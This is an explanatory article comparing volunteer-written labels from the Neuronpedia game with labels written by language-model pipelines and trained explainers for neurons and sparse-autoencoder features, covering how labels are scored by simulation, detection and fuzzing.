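# Human volunteer versus automated labeling of interpretability features

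## Features, labels and how a label is scored

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network, the type of program behind chatbots and image recognition. A neural network learns its behavior from data and stores what it learns as a very large set of numbers that nobody can read directly. Interpretability researchers break the network into small parts and give each part a short text label saying what it responds to, such as "Hebrew text" or "legal language". These labels are hypotheses and may be wrong.

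Researchers used to write such labels by hand. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented labels that GPT-4 had written for all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2. Later that year volunteers began writing labels in a game on the website Neuronpedia. Pipelines built on language models have since produced millions of labels. Those who favor human labelers claim that people write more accurate labels, notice when one part of a network has several meanings, and provide a check that automated scoring lacks.

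### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neuron is one unit of a neural network. For each piece of input it outputs a number, its activation, and a high number means a strong response. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so each of its neurons has one activation for every token. Labeling a network would be slow but simple if every neuron stood for one recognizable thing.

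Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. It also reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons with a single meaning monosemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) notes that polysemantic neurons are hard to describe concisely. For example, an accurate label for the citations neuron has to be a list of unrelated items.

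The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows this happening in very small networks. One of them had five neurons and ten features to represent. When each feature was present in at most 4 percent of inputs, the network represented each one with a different pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so all ten features fit, and each neuron helped represent four features. This works because rare features seldom occur together, so it is usually clear which pair is active.

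Superposition always produces polysemantic neurons, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists other causes, including features that happen not to line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example without superposition. A network has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different next word. If the neuron fires only in A, the next word is certain in A and one of three equally likely words otherwise, so the average loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the next word is always one of two equally likely words and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

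A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first in a longer but mostly empty code. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the standard version, which in slightly simplified notation is:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the list of activations at one token, E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The list z is the new code, and x̂ is the approximation of x rebuilt from z. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity in z, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most entries of z to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant without the penalty, which keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

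In work on SAEs, a "feature" usually means one entry of z, together with the direction in the original activations that D assigns to it. Some papers call this a "latent" instead. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

SAEs are a response to superposition. If a network packs many rare features into few neurons, a wider code in which only a few entries are active at a time might separate them again, one to a unit. Early results were encouraging. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's summary of the work by Bricken and colleagues, mentions separate features for DNA sequences, legal language and nutrition statements, most of them not visible in any single neuron. One of the researchers also rated 162 features and neurons blind, on a scale where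 anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not even form a guess, though these ratings reflect one person's judgment on a small sample. Bricken and colleagues doubted that their features were completely monosemantic, and thought that the weaker activations might have other meanings.

### From examples to a label

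People and language models both usually write labels from examples of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical pipeline. They ran a model and its SAE over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens in each excerpt, and noted how strong each activation was. A second language model, the explainer, read the excerpts and wrote the label.

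The instructions to the explainer include a short demonstration. It marks "over the moon" in the first excerpt, "till the cows come home" in the second and "than meets the eye" in the third. The activations range from 5 to 9 and peak at "moon". The surrounding words share only a cheerful tone and an occasional exclamation mark. The label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

A person would label a feature in much the same way. They would look at the marked words, then at the surrounding text, then try a description and check whether it fits the remaining excerpts. EleutherAI, the research group where this pipeline began, wrote those steps into one version of its instructions to imitate a human labeler.

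Pipelines differ in which excerpts they show the labeler. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI's 2023 method ran the network on 50,000 excerpts and showed the explainer the 20 with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. Players of the Neuronpedia game also worked from top-activating examples. These show a feature at its clearest, but Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who sees only the top examples, because the other meanings appear at lower activations.

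Most labels describe a feature's input, meaning the text that makes it active, but some features are better labeled by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with no simple pattern in the text that activates it, but when the researchers activated it themselves, the model produced words related to reputation.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

A label needs testing on text that the labeler has not seen. Three tests are common in this field, and in each a language model performs the task with the label as its only information about the feature.

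The oldest is the simulation score, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's announcement. A language model called the simulator reads the label and a new text, and predicts how active the neuron or feature will be on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

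r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

In this formula, aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A score of 1 means the real and predicted activations rise and fall together exactly. Chance would give a score of 0, and a negative score means the prediction tends to go up where the activation goes down.

In an invented example, a feature responds to dogs. In the five words "no cat, dog or leash", it is strongly active on "dog" and weakly active on "leash". One labeler labels it "dogs" and another labels it "pets".

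| | no | cat | dog | or | leash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "dogs" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "pets" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations and the predictions from "dogs" both average 2. Subtracting the averages, multiplying the differences word by word and adding the products gives 60 for the top of the fraction. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. For "pets" the same steps give 40 / √(48 × 120), or about 0.53. The wrong guess on "cat" lowers the broader label's score by nearly half, while missing the weak response to "leash" lowers the first label's score only slightly. The simulator predicted 10 on "dog" where the true activation was 8, but this doesn't affect the score because correlation doesn't depend on scale.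 A prediction of 5 would also have scored 0.97.

Detection is an easier task. A language model is given the label and a handful of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each passage. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, the label is about positions in American football, especially the tight end. The correct answer is yes for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. EleutherAI's version used five activating passages from each tenth of the activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones, and added twenty random passages in which the feature was inactive.

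Fuzzing tests a label on individual words. The model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. For the football label, marks around "tight end" are correct, while marks around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are wrong. EleutherAI made the wrong versions by marking inactive words at random, as many as a correct version usually has.

Some papers report detection and fuzzing scores as accuracy and others as the area under a curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. On either measure, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Paulo and colleagues assigned labels to features at random, the median score was 0.51 for both detection and fuzzing.

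Fuzzing and detection can produce very different scores for the same label. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that is active on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because". Its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing because it identifies the right kind of word, but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because it includes too little about the passages in which that word activates the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the scores also depend on how researchers set up the test, including which texts they draw.

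### Precision and recall

A label can be too broad or too narrow, and a single score may not show which. The standard example is a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If a collection of text contains "stop" 100 times, 10 of them after "don't" and 10 after "won't", the feature fires 20 times.

Recall is the share of the feature's activations that the label covers. Precision is the share of the cases covered by the label in which the feature is active. The label "the word stop" covers all 20 activations, so its recall is 100 percent, but it also covers 80 cases in which the feature is inactive, so its precision is 20 percent. The label "stop after don't" covers only cases in which the feature is active, so its precision is 100 percent, but it misses half of the activations, so its recall is 50 percent.

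The example comes from a real neuron in OpenAI's 2023 work. According to Gao and colleagues, a label covering every "stop" got a high simulation score there because simulation scoring depends far more on recall than on precision.

The choice of excerpts pushes a label toward one fault or the other. Paulo and colleagues had the explainer label one feature twice. It wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, from the top-activating examples, and a looser label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy from examples across the whole activation range. The looser label scored 0.93 on detection, against 0.74 for the narrower one. For another feature, the top examples produced a clear label about food and leftovers that scored 0.89, while the mixed sample produced a vague one about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. On average, labels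 written from the wider sample scored higher.

### Who labels and who judges

Human labelers differ in pay, training and expertise. A volunteer is an unpaid member of the public or a hobbyist, like the players on Neuronpedia. A crowd worker does short tasks for small payments through an online marketplace, normally with brief instructions. A contractor works for a laboratory under a longer arrangement, which allows more training and feedback. An expert is a researcher in the field or a specialist in the subject that the features are about. Results from one group may not apply to another, because a volunteer who enjoys the puzzle and a crowd worker paid by the item have different reasons to examine a difficult feature carefully, and neither knows as much as an interpretability researcher about how these networks behave.

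People can also do two jobs. They can write a label by finding a pattern in the examples and putting it into words, or they can judge how well an existing label fits. Bills and colleagues used contractors for both, and their researchers separately wrote some early labels for comparison. At EleutherAI, one researcher wrote labels for 35 features to compare with a model's labels for 350. Paulo and colleagues asked human raters only to judge labels. The raters read a label next to a passage and chose one of four grades, from unrelated to the text up to a correct description of the active tokens.

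Someone who writes poor labels may still be good at spotting them, so writing labels and judging them need separate evidence. The results of judging also depend on which inputs the judges see. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes what may be the most common form of human evaluation, in which crowd workers look at inputs that strongly activate a neuron and say whether the label fits them. The paper proves that this procedure measures only recall. The workers never see an input that does not activate the neuron, so they cannot tell when a label is too broad.

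There are three views on how to divide the work between people and models. One is that volunteers should write the labels. Neuronpedia built its game in the hope that their contributions would help train models to explain neurons accurately. OpenAI argued that models should write the labels, because manual inspection cannot keep up with networks of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Others would have models write the labels and people check them, much as in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), where a psychologist audits a language model's labels and a panel of three decides the uncertain cases.

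## The case for volunteer labelers and the Neuronpedia game

Neuronpedia is largely the work of Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Lin (2025) explains in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, and used data and code that OpenAI had released. Within weeks, Lin turned it into a game in which anyone could label neurons.

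### Why ask volunteers

In the comments on Neuronpedia's page on the funding site Manifund, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a reader asked why the network could not generate the labels itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 had already labeled these neurons, but that its labels "aren't great", which was why Neuronpedia was seeking human help. OpenAI had also called the labels imperfect when it released them.

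Neurons that support Lin's complaint are easy to find. For one of them, GPT-4 wrote "numbers, punctuations, and academic context-related words", while a Neuronpedia user wrote "Games and recreational activities". Another user listed examples, including basketball, poker, chess, a fantasy game and the programming language C++. Both users were far more specific than GPT-4, although C++ suggests that the label about games is incomplete. An early player who had worked through about 20 neurons noticed that GPT-4 tended to propose vague topics and moods for neurons that respond to particular keywords or turns of phrase.

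Lin also believed that people would do this work for fun. Someone had described AI to Lin as "the greatest crossword puzzle of all time", and Lin hoped to turn the energy of millions of people toward AI safety, whether or not they realized they were helping. The game required no technical knowledge, and Lin imagined people playing it every day, like Wordle. One early player compared it to Foldit, a game in which volunteers work on protein folding.

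Even millions of players could not label every neuron in a large network, so Lin planned to use their labels to train a model that could. Players would write labels, a language model would score them, and Neuronpedia would use the results to fine-tune (train further) a model to label other neurons accurately. A few thousand good human labels might then improve millions of machine-written ones. This is the strongest part of the case for volunteers, because human work does not have to grow with the size of the network. However, Lin reports no finished model, so the plan remains untested. Lin also wanted to learn from how players reached good labels, including which excerpts they looked at and which neurons they found easy.

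GPT-2 is an old model, but Lin hoped that the lessons from labeling it would carry over to larger ones. For example, if people could identify a neuron for violent actions in a modern model, developers might reduce its influence, though Lin warned that this could damage something else.

### How the game worked

The game launched with the neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 small. It presented each neuron as a word puzzle, with the top-activating text as clues and any existing labels below. A player could vote for an existing label, write a new one, or skip the neuron. Skipping earned a point, and one player complained that this made the points meaningless. Lin introduced the rule because if players could earn points only by voting, they would be tempted to vote for bad labels.

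An automatic scorer, whose code Neuronpedia later published, rated each new label. It calculated OpenAI's simulation score on the 20 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, each 64 tokens long. In a sample test included with the code, the label "fast animals" scores 0.89 on the texts "the quick brown fox" and "spotted leopard sprints at", where the activations are strongest on "fox" and "leopard" and weaker on "quick" and "sprints". The site showed players their scores as numbers up to 100.

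The volunteers were unpaid, but each automated score cost about $0.24, which Lin paid out of personal funds. Lin therefore limited each player to 3 new labels a day, then raised the limit to 10 soon after launch, so a single player could cost up to $2.40 a day. The limit stopped some players just as they were getting interested. Two of them suggested that the site accept unscored labels and use votes to identify the good ones. Lin liked the idea but pointed out that most labels had few votes or none.

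The later version was a role-playing game with pixel art, collectibles, leaderboards and an item shop. Players wrote labels in one mode and checked the accuracy of labels in another, called Dig Mode. Each check earned bones, a currency that players could spend on hats for their characters and pets. When the game left its test period, Lin had not yet connected these checks to the scores that labels received from the language model.

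Several early players, some of them researchers, objected that single neurons were the wrong thing to label. Lin had already listed this as a way the project could fail, and added about 3,000 SAE features before the public release. The objection looks weaker now because Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

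### Confirmation bias and duplicate labels

Two players worried that existing labels would influence anyone who saw them. One of them avoided looking at the suggestions before forming an opinion, and asked for an option to hide them. Lin agreed there was some risk of confirmation bias, but displayed the labels to limit duplicates.

The site rejected exact copies but accepted near-copies, so "banana" and "bananas" could both be labels for one neuron. Lin saw that this would split the vote. If "banana" gets four votes, "bananas" gets three, and a worse label, "cherry", gets five, then "cherry" wins even though most voters preferred some form of "banana". Near-copies did accumulate on Neuronpedia. For example, one neuron has six user labels, five of which mention the minutes in a time of day. Three of those five also mention the letter k, apparently a second meaning. Lin considered having GPT-4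 detect similar labels and count them as votes for the original, but this risked losing good labels, because two labels that look almost the same can get very different scores.

### What the players produced

Lin has given figures at several points, and they count different things. By the public release, players had submitted more than 3,000 labels, cast over 500 votes and verified over 2,000 labels. Over half of the submitted labels had outscored GPT-4's. Shortly before the game closed, Lin reported about 20,000 explanations and 10,000 digs in a progress update for Neuronpedia's funding page. In 2025 Lin wrote that the site had collected over 10,000 user-submitted labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

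Of the two larger label totals, only the one from 2025 explicitly counts users' labels. The 20,000 may include GPT-4's labels, which were on the site from the start, or Lin may have counted in some other way. The 10,000 digs are checks on labels, so they belong in neither total. Lin doesn't give the number of players in any of these accounts, so a small group of enthusiasts may have written most of the labels.

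### Did half of the labels really beat GPT-4?

If half of the players' labels scored higher than GPT-4's, the other half scored the same or lower. The same split would occur if people and GPT-4 were equally good and luck decided each comparison, so at face value the result shows neither to be better.

Human labelers look better against GPT-4 if several people label each neuron and the site keeps the best attempt. Suppose three players and GPT-4 each write a label independently, and all four are equally skilled. The top-scoring label will come from a player three times out of four. But GPT-4 could also make three attempts, so this is an argument for collecting more labels per neuron, whether from people or from GPT-4.

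Even the draw is hard to interpret, because players could see GPT-4's label before they wrote their own. Lin confirmed that an advanced mode displayed each label's author and score. Players also had a high score to beat, and one described wanting to try again after submitting a label that fell short of it. Players could edit GPT-4's label instead of starting from scratch, and some probably did. For the neuron that responds to minutes, GPT-4 wrote "numbers and punctuation marks related to time". One Neuronpedia user wrote "numbers and punctuation related to time, usually the minutes portion of a given time". The second label is better, but about half its wording may come from the first.

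Players also had some control over which neurons they labeled. In the original game the site chose the next neuron, but players could skip it. They could vote for GPT-4's label instead of writing their own, so they had most reason to write one when GPT-4's was bad. By early 2024 they could also open the page of any SAE feature that interested them and label it. The 10,000 labels are therefore unlikely to be representative of neurons in general, and they probably overrepresent neurons that GPT-4 labeled badly.

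A language model did all the grading, and it used only top-activating text, much the same material that players had as clues. This kind of test rarely catches a label that is too broad. Lin gave the example of a neuron whose top texts contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best label would be "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" would often score higher. The texts include few cats without a color, so leaving the color out of the label lowers its score very little.

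Neuronpedia lists real neurons with the same problem. One is active on the token "she", but only at the beginning of the word "shelled". GPT-4's label, "female pronouns and related phrases", got the top score because it leads the simulator to predict activity on "she". A player's label scored lower, though Lin considered it far better. For a neuron with the same GPT-4 label, Neuronpedia lists the alternative "the letters she highlighted in the first half of the word shelled". Another label for that neuron mentions phrases such as "force her", so GPT-4 may have been partly right about the pronouns.

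The scorer could also rate a player's poor label too highly. For another neuron, "the word 'time'" scored higher than a label about spending time, though Lin thought the second described the activations better. Neuronpedia credits neither label to GPT-4, whose own label was about the passage of time and time-related activities, so a player seems to have beaten GPT-4 with a label that was only more literal. Lin suggested testing labels on ten top texts and ten random ones, which would have made it harder for such labels to win.

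Even two labels for the same neuron may have been tested differently. Players could try new text on a neuron, and sometimes found text that activated it more strongly than any existing example. Lin acknowledged on Neuronpedia's funding page that the site did not re-score older labels when this happened. The neuron pages discussed here now show "No Scores" beside every label, so they can't be used to recheck the results.

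The game gives reasonable evidence that interested volunteers who could see GPT-4's label could often improve on it in 2023. It doesn't establish that people write better labels than GPT-4 when both start from the same material, because the game was not a fair comparison of the two. A fair comparison would use randomly chosen neurons and give people and GPT-4 the same excerpts and the same number of attempts, with no existing labels shown and no option to skip. The test texts would be new to both, and would include weak activations and passages in which the neuron is inactive. People who didn't know who had written each label would check a sample of the scores, and the results would include the average difference in scores as well as the share of wins.

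### Why the game closed

Neuronpedia closed the game in early 2024. Lin later wrote that it had been interesting but "not the most impactful use of an interpretability platform", because it served one part of one research question, while the site could help many more researchers. Lin credits the new direction to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who had trained SAEs on GPT-2 small.

Bloom's SAEs also made the labeling task much larger. When Neuronpedia uploaded them, the site gained about 295,000 feature pages, all from one small model. That was roughly thirty times the number of labels users had submitted over the life of the game.

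According to Neuronpedia's funding page, the project had spent all its earlier grants by 9 February 2024. Lin was paying for the site personally, working more than 70 hours a week and looking for $250,000 to keep it running for a year. Austin Chen, one of the first donors, had given $2,500 largely because the site was well made, and had little sense of whether the game would be useful for AI safety. Lin had also found it difficult to serve both players and researchers. Unlike a Wordle puzzle, a neuron has no official answer, so a low score could seem unfair.

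Neither Lin nor Bloom gave the quality of the players' labels as a reason for closing the game. But in *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) called GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels for the new features "not currently amazing", though they expected to improve them over time. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety work, then paid for a year of the new version.

### What people contribute now

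People could still contribute their judgment on the research site. Lin and Bloom let users bookmark features, share lists of them, and comment on both. Users could also type in a sentence and see whether it activated a feature. Lin and Bloom considered this a crucial check on a researcher's understanding, because top-activating examples can mislead. In their demonstration, a new sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine activates a feature that seems to be about *Star Wars*.

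People could still write labels. When Neuronpedia first uploaded Bloom's features, Lin told Bloom that anyone could submit a label for a feature and have it scored, and reported a score of 96 for a label on another *Star Wars* feature. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), which still applied in August 2026, covers users who vote on labels or add new ones. The site may credit them by username and export their labels for researchers to analyze.

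By October 2026 the game had disappeared from the home page. Neuronpedia now describes itself as an open source interpretability platform and offers a search over 50 million features and other directions, along with tools for changing a model's behavior and tracing its internal steps. Its blog posts from 2026 are about new research tools, including one that translates a model's internal activity directly into text. None of the posts' titles mentions volunteer labels.

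Neuronpedia's neuron pages still show old player labels, next to a button that has a Claude model write a new one. One feature of a newer model, Meta's Llama 3.1, has only the label "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", which GPT-4o mini wrote at the request of a bot. Nobody has commented on the feature or added it to a list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the label for another feature at the request of a named Neuronpedia user.

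## The case for automated labeling

By March 2025, Neuronpedia held over 50 million explanations, almost all written by language models. Its users had submitted about one label for every 5,000 explanations. Supporters of automation argue that no group of people could match the models' output, and that machine-written labels will get cheaper and better as language models improve.

### More features than people can label

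In 2024 EleutherAI estimated the cost of labeling 1.5 million SAE features from GPT-2. At one minute each, labeling them by hand would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. One minute is optimistic. For *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert labeled 100 neurons by hand and spent about 3.6 minutes on each, including time to test and revise the labels. At that pace, 1.5 million labels would take 90,000 hours.

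The Neuronpedia game collected only about 10,000 labels in total. About 410 players could label 1.5 million features in a year if each wrote the game's limit of 10 new labels every day, but they would have to start again whenever researchers trained a new SAE, because each SAE learns its own set of features. Scoring 1.5 million volunteer labels would also cost $360,000 at the $0.24 that Lin paid for each score.

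Labeling every feature lets researchers search for features by topic. Someone who wants to know how a model handles medical questions needs only the features involved and could label those by hand, but would first have to find them among thousands or millions of unlabeled ones. Choi and colleagues labeled all 458,752 neurons in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and built a tool for exploring the model through these labels. With it, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

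### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote each label from the neuron's top-activating texts, then used the label alone to predict the neuron's activations on a set of test texts. The correlation between the predicted and real activations was the label's simulation score.

Most neurons are rarely active, so random text may contain almost no activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. To check that the correlation measured something useful, the researchers replaced neurons' real activations with the predicted ones and looked at how much GPT-2's output changed. As Atkinson and Feucht explain, this test took too much computation for regular use, but OpenAI found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute.

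All 307,200 neurons got a label, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity throughout the first five test texts would have scored 0.227, because OpenAI's files list the top-activating texts first. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI described most of these neurons as not very interesting.

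The neurons themselves were part of the problem. OpenAI also looked for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easier to label. GPT-4 wrote a label for a random direction and predicted its activations. The researchers then adjusted the direction to bring its real activations closer to the predictions, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. The comparison favors the directions, because the procedure adjusted each one to fit its label. Still, GPT-4 could evidently describe a part of a network well if it had a simple meaning. Paulo and colleagues later found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons.

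Scores also fell sharply when OpenAI labeled the neurons of larger models. This was a serious weakness in a method meant for models too large to inspect by hand.

OpenAI found several ways to raise label scores. One was to have GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to a label, then revise the label based on the network's activations on them. The announcement gives no figure for the gain, but later labeling agents use the same method. More capable models also wrote better labels on average, though even GPT-4's were worse than those of OpenAI's human labelers. OpenAI expected labels to improve further as models became more capable.

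### EleutherAI's open pipeline

EleutherAI released its pipeline as open-source software in July 2024. It followed the same overall plan as OpenAI's, but it gave the explainer different examples in a different format, and its scoring was much cheaper.

OpenAI gave GPT-4 a list with one token per line and the activation next to it, which breaks up the text and makes it hard to read. EleutherAI kept each excerpt whole and put double angle brackets around the active words. Choi and colleagues compared OpenAI's format with a highlighted one similar to EleutherAI's, using GPT-4o mini as the explainer, and got higher scores with the highlighted text.

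EleutherAI also drew examples from the whole range of activation strengths, which made some labels too broad but raised scores on average. Showing the explainer more examples raised scores only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels did not score much higher than those of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, although EleutherAI had not adapted its instructions to Claude. The instructions that imitated a human labeler's step-by-step reasoning led models to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels.

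Most of the savings came from replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing, which need only a yes or no for each passage. In EleutherAI's measurements, testing a label on five passages took about 24,000 input tokens with simulation and under 800 with detection or fuzzing. At July 2024 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, testing a million features would cost $96,000 with simulation and $2,540 with either detection or fuzzing. Detection and fuzzing scores agreed fairly well with simulation scores, with a correlation of 0.61.

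EleutherAI estimated that labeling all 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its price table suggests that these totals cover testing each label on only a few passages. Paulo and colleagues estimated that Llama could write a million labels for $200, but that fuzzing them on 100 passages each would cost about $6,800, more than thirty times as much.

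An automated pipeline can't label every feature, however little it costs. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 15 percent never became active in the text the researchers used, so the explainer had no examples to read. With longer passages, the share fell to 5 percent. The excerpts were also too short for the explainer to explain a feature that depends on something several paragraphs earlier.

### Explainers trained for the task

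GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 are general-purpose models that write labels when instructed to. Since 2024, researchers have also trained models specifically for this task.

Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce began by generating many labels for each neuron and keeping the best. To make the labels more varied, they showed the explainer different examples each time. For one neuron in the last layer, four of the five labels they show are vague or wrong, and score between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth lists word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and scores 0.86. The average score of the best label rises quickly over the first few labels generated and then levels off.

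Scoring so many labels with a large simulator would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations directly. They then generated 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, picked the highest-scoring ones, and trained GPT-4o mini to produce labels like those. The trained explainer needed 50 attempts to reach a score that would have taken the untrained one about 150. For each neuron in the full set, they kept the best of 25 labels from the trained explainer.

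On 100 neurons, these labels averaged 0.61, slightly higher than the expert's. This average isn't comparable with OpenAI's much lower results from 2023, because the network, the texts and the simulator were all different. When the researchers changed only the simulator, using an untrained Llama model and following OpenAI's method, the same labels averaged 0.38. They also warn that a trained simulator may learn links between labels and activations that make no sense to people, and so give high scores to labels that people would find less useful.

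Newer explainers don't need example texts. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start with an instruction-tuned copy of the model they are studying. They add the feature's direction to the copy's internal activity while it reads a request to explain the feature. The copy can't explain features reliably at first, so they train it on thousands of Neuronpedia labels written by GPT-4o mini.

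They then train it further on the model's real activations:

1. The explainer writes six labels for a feature it has not seen before.
2. Another language model writes four short texts to fit each label.
3. The researchers run the texts through the original model and record the highest activation that each label's texts produce.
4. They pair the best label with a plausible one that produced a weaker activation, and train the explainer to prefer the best.

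After thousands of features, the researchers repeat the process with the improved explainer. In one case, GPT-5 had labeled a feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A test text written from that label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label was about film titles containing the word "Hates". A text with invented titles such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* activated the feature more strongly than any example stored on Neuronpedia.

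The main test was generative accuracy. A language model wrote ten new sentences from each label, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature to at least half its known maximum. The average over six layers in three models was 27 percent for GPT-4o mini's labels, 41 percent for GPT-5's, 43 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 49 percent for the trained explainer's. Switching from GPT-4o mini to a newer general-purpose model achieved most of the trained explainer's gain, which supports OpenAI's prediction that labels would improve as models did.

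This test favors narrow labels. The label "stop after don't" from the earlier example would get a perfect score, even though it misses half of the activations. The training also rewards narrow labels. He et al. noticed a related problem when they had the explainer choose among more candidates. Generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing the feature's effect on the model's output.

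The trained explainer's labels are also more distinct from one another. Neuronpedia labeled two unrelated features "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". The trained explainer described the first in terms of HTML and CSS elements and the second in terms of code for setting up databases. Among the tenth of feature pairs with the least similar directions, He and colleagues found that 16 percent had Neuronpedia labels that ranked in the most similar tenth, compared with 4 percent for the trained explainer's labels.

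Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, also trained explainers to work from a feature's direction alone, and compared three sizes of model. Agreement with Neuronpedia's labels rose with model size, from 15 percent at 1 billion parameters to 35 percent at 4 billion and 49 percent at 27 billion, for features about a quarter of the way through each network and with the same number of training labels. Agreement was much lower for features in late layers. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with an existing label does not prove that the new one is right. A trained explainer of this kind also saves researchers from running a large collection of text through the network each time they train an SAE.

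These projects carried out a version of Lin's plan to train an explainer on the labels from the Neuronpedia game. Choi and colleagues and He and colleagues instead trained theirs on labels that language models had written, using activations to select the good ones, so they did not need thousands of human labels to start from.

### Agents that test their own labels

An interpretability researcher who suspects that a feature responds to French would type in some French and check whether the feature activates. The OpenAI and EleutherAI pipelines didn't normally run such tests. Their explainer wrote a label after reading a fixed set of examples. An agent, which is a language model that can use tools over many steps, can run experiments before it settles on a label. MAIA, an early example, investigated neurons in image models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it could generate new images, edit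 existing ones, and use the resulting activations to decide what to try next.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) applies this approach to language models with a system called InterpAgent. The agent starts with an ordinary label based on top-activating examples. It then writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them all through the model. Seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, show where the label is weak. For example, a poor detection score suggests the label is too broad. The agent then revises the label to fix these faults and tests the new versions. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both.

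For one feature, the original label was about knowledge and understanding, particularly of technology and troubleshooting. Texts that fitted this label activated the feature no more than the control texts did. All four revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original had missed. The best of them separated the two sets of texts by about 2.5 standard deviations. But another revised label, with almost the same wording, did worse than the original on this measure, so a test with 24 texts can be very noisy.

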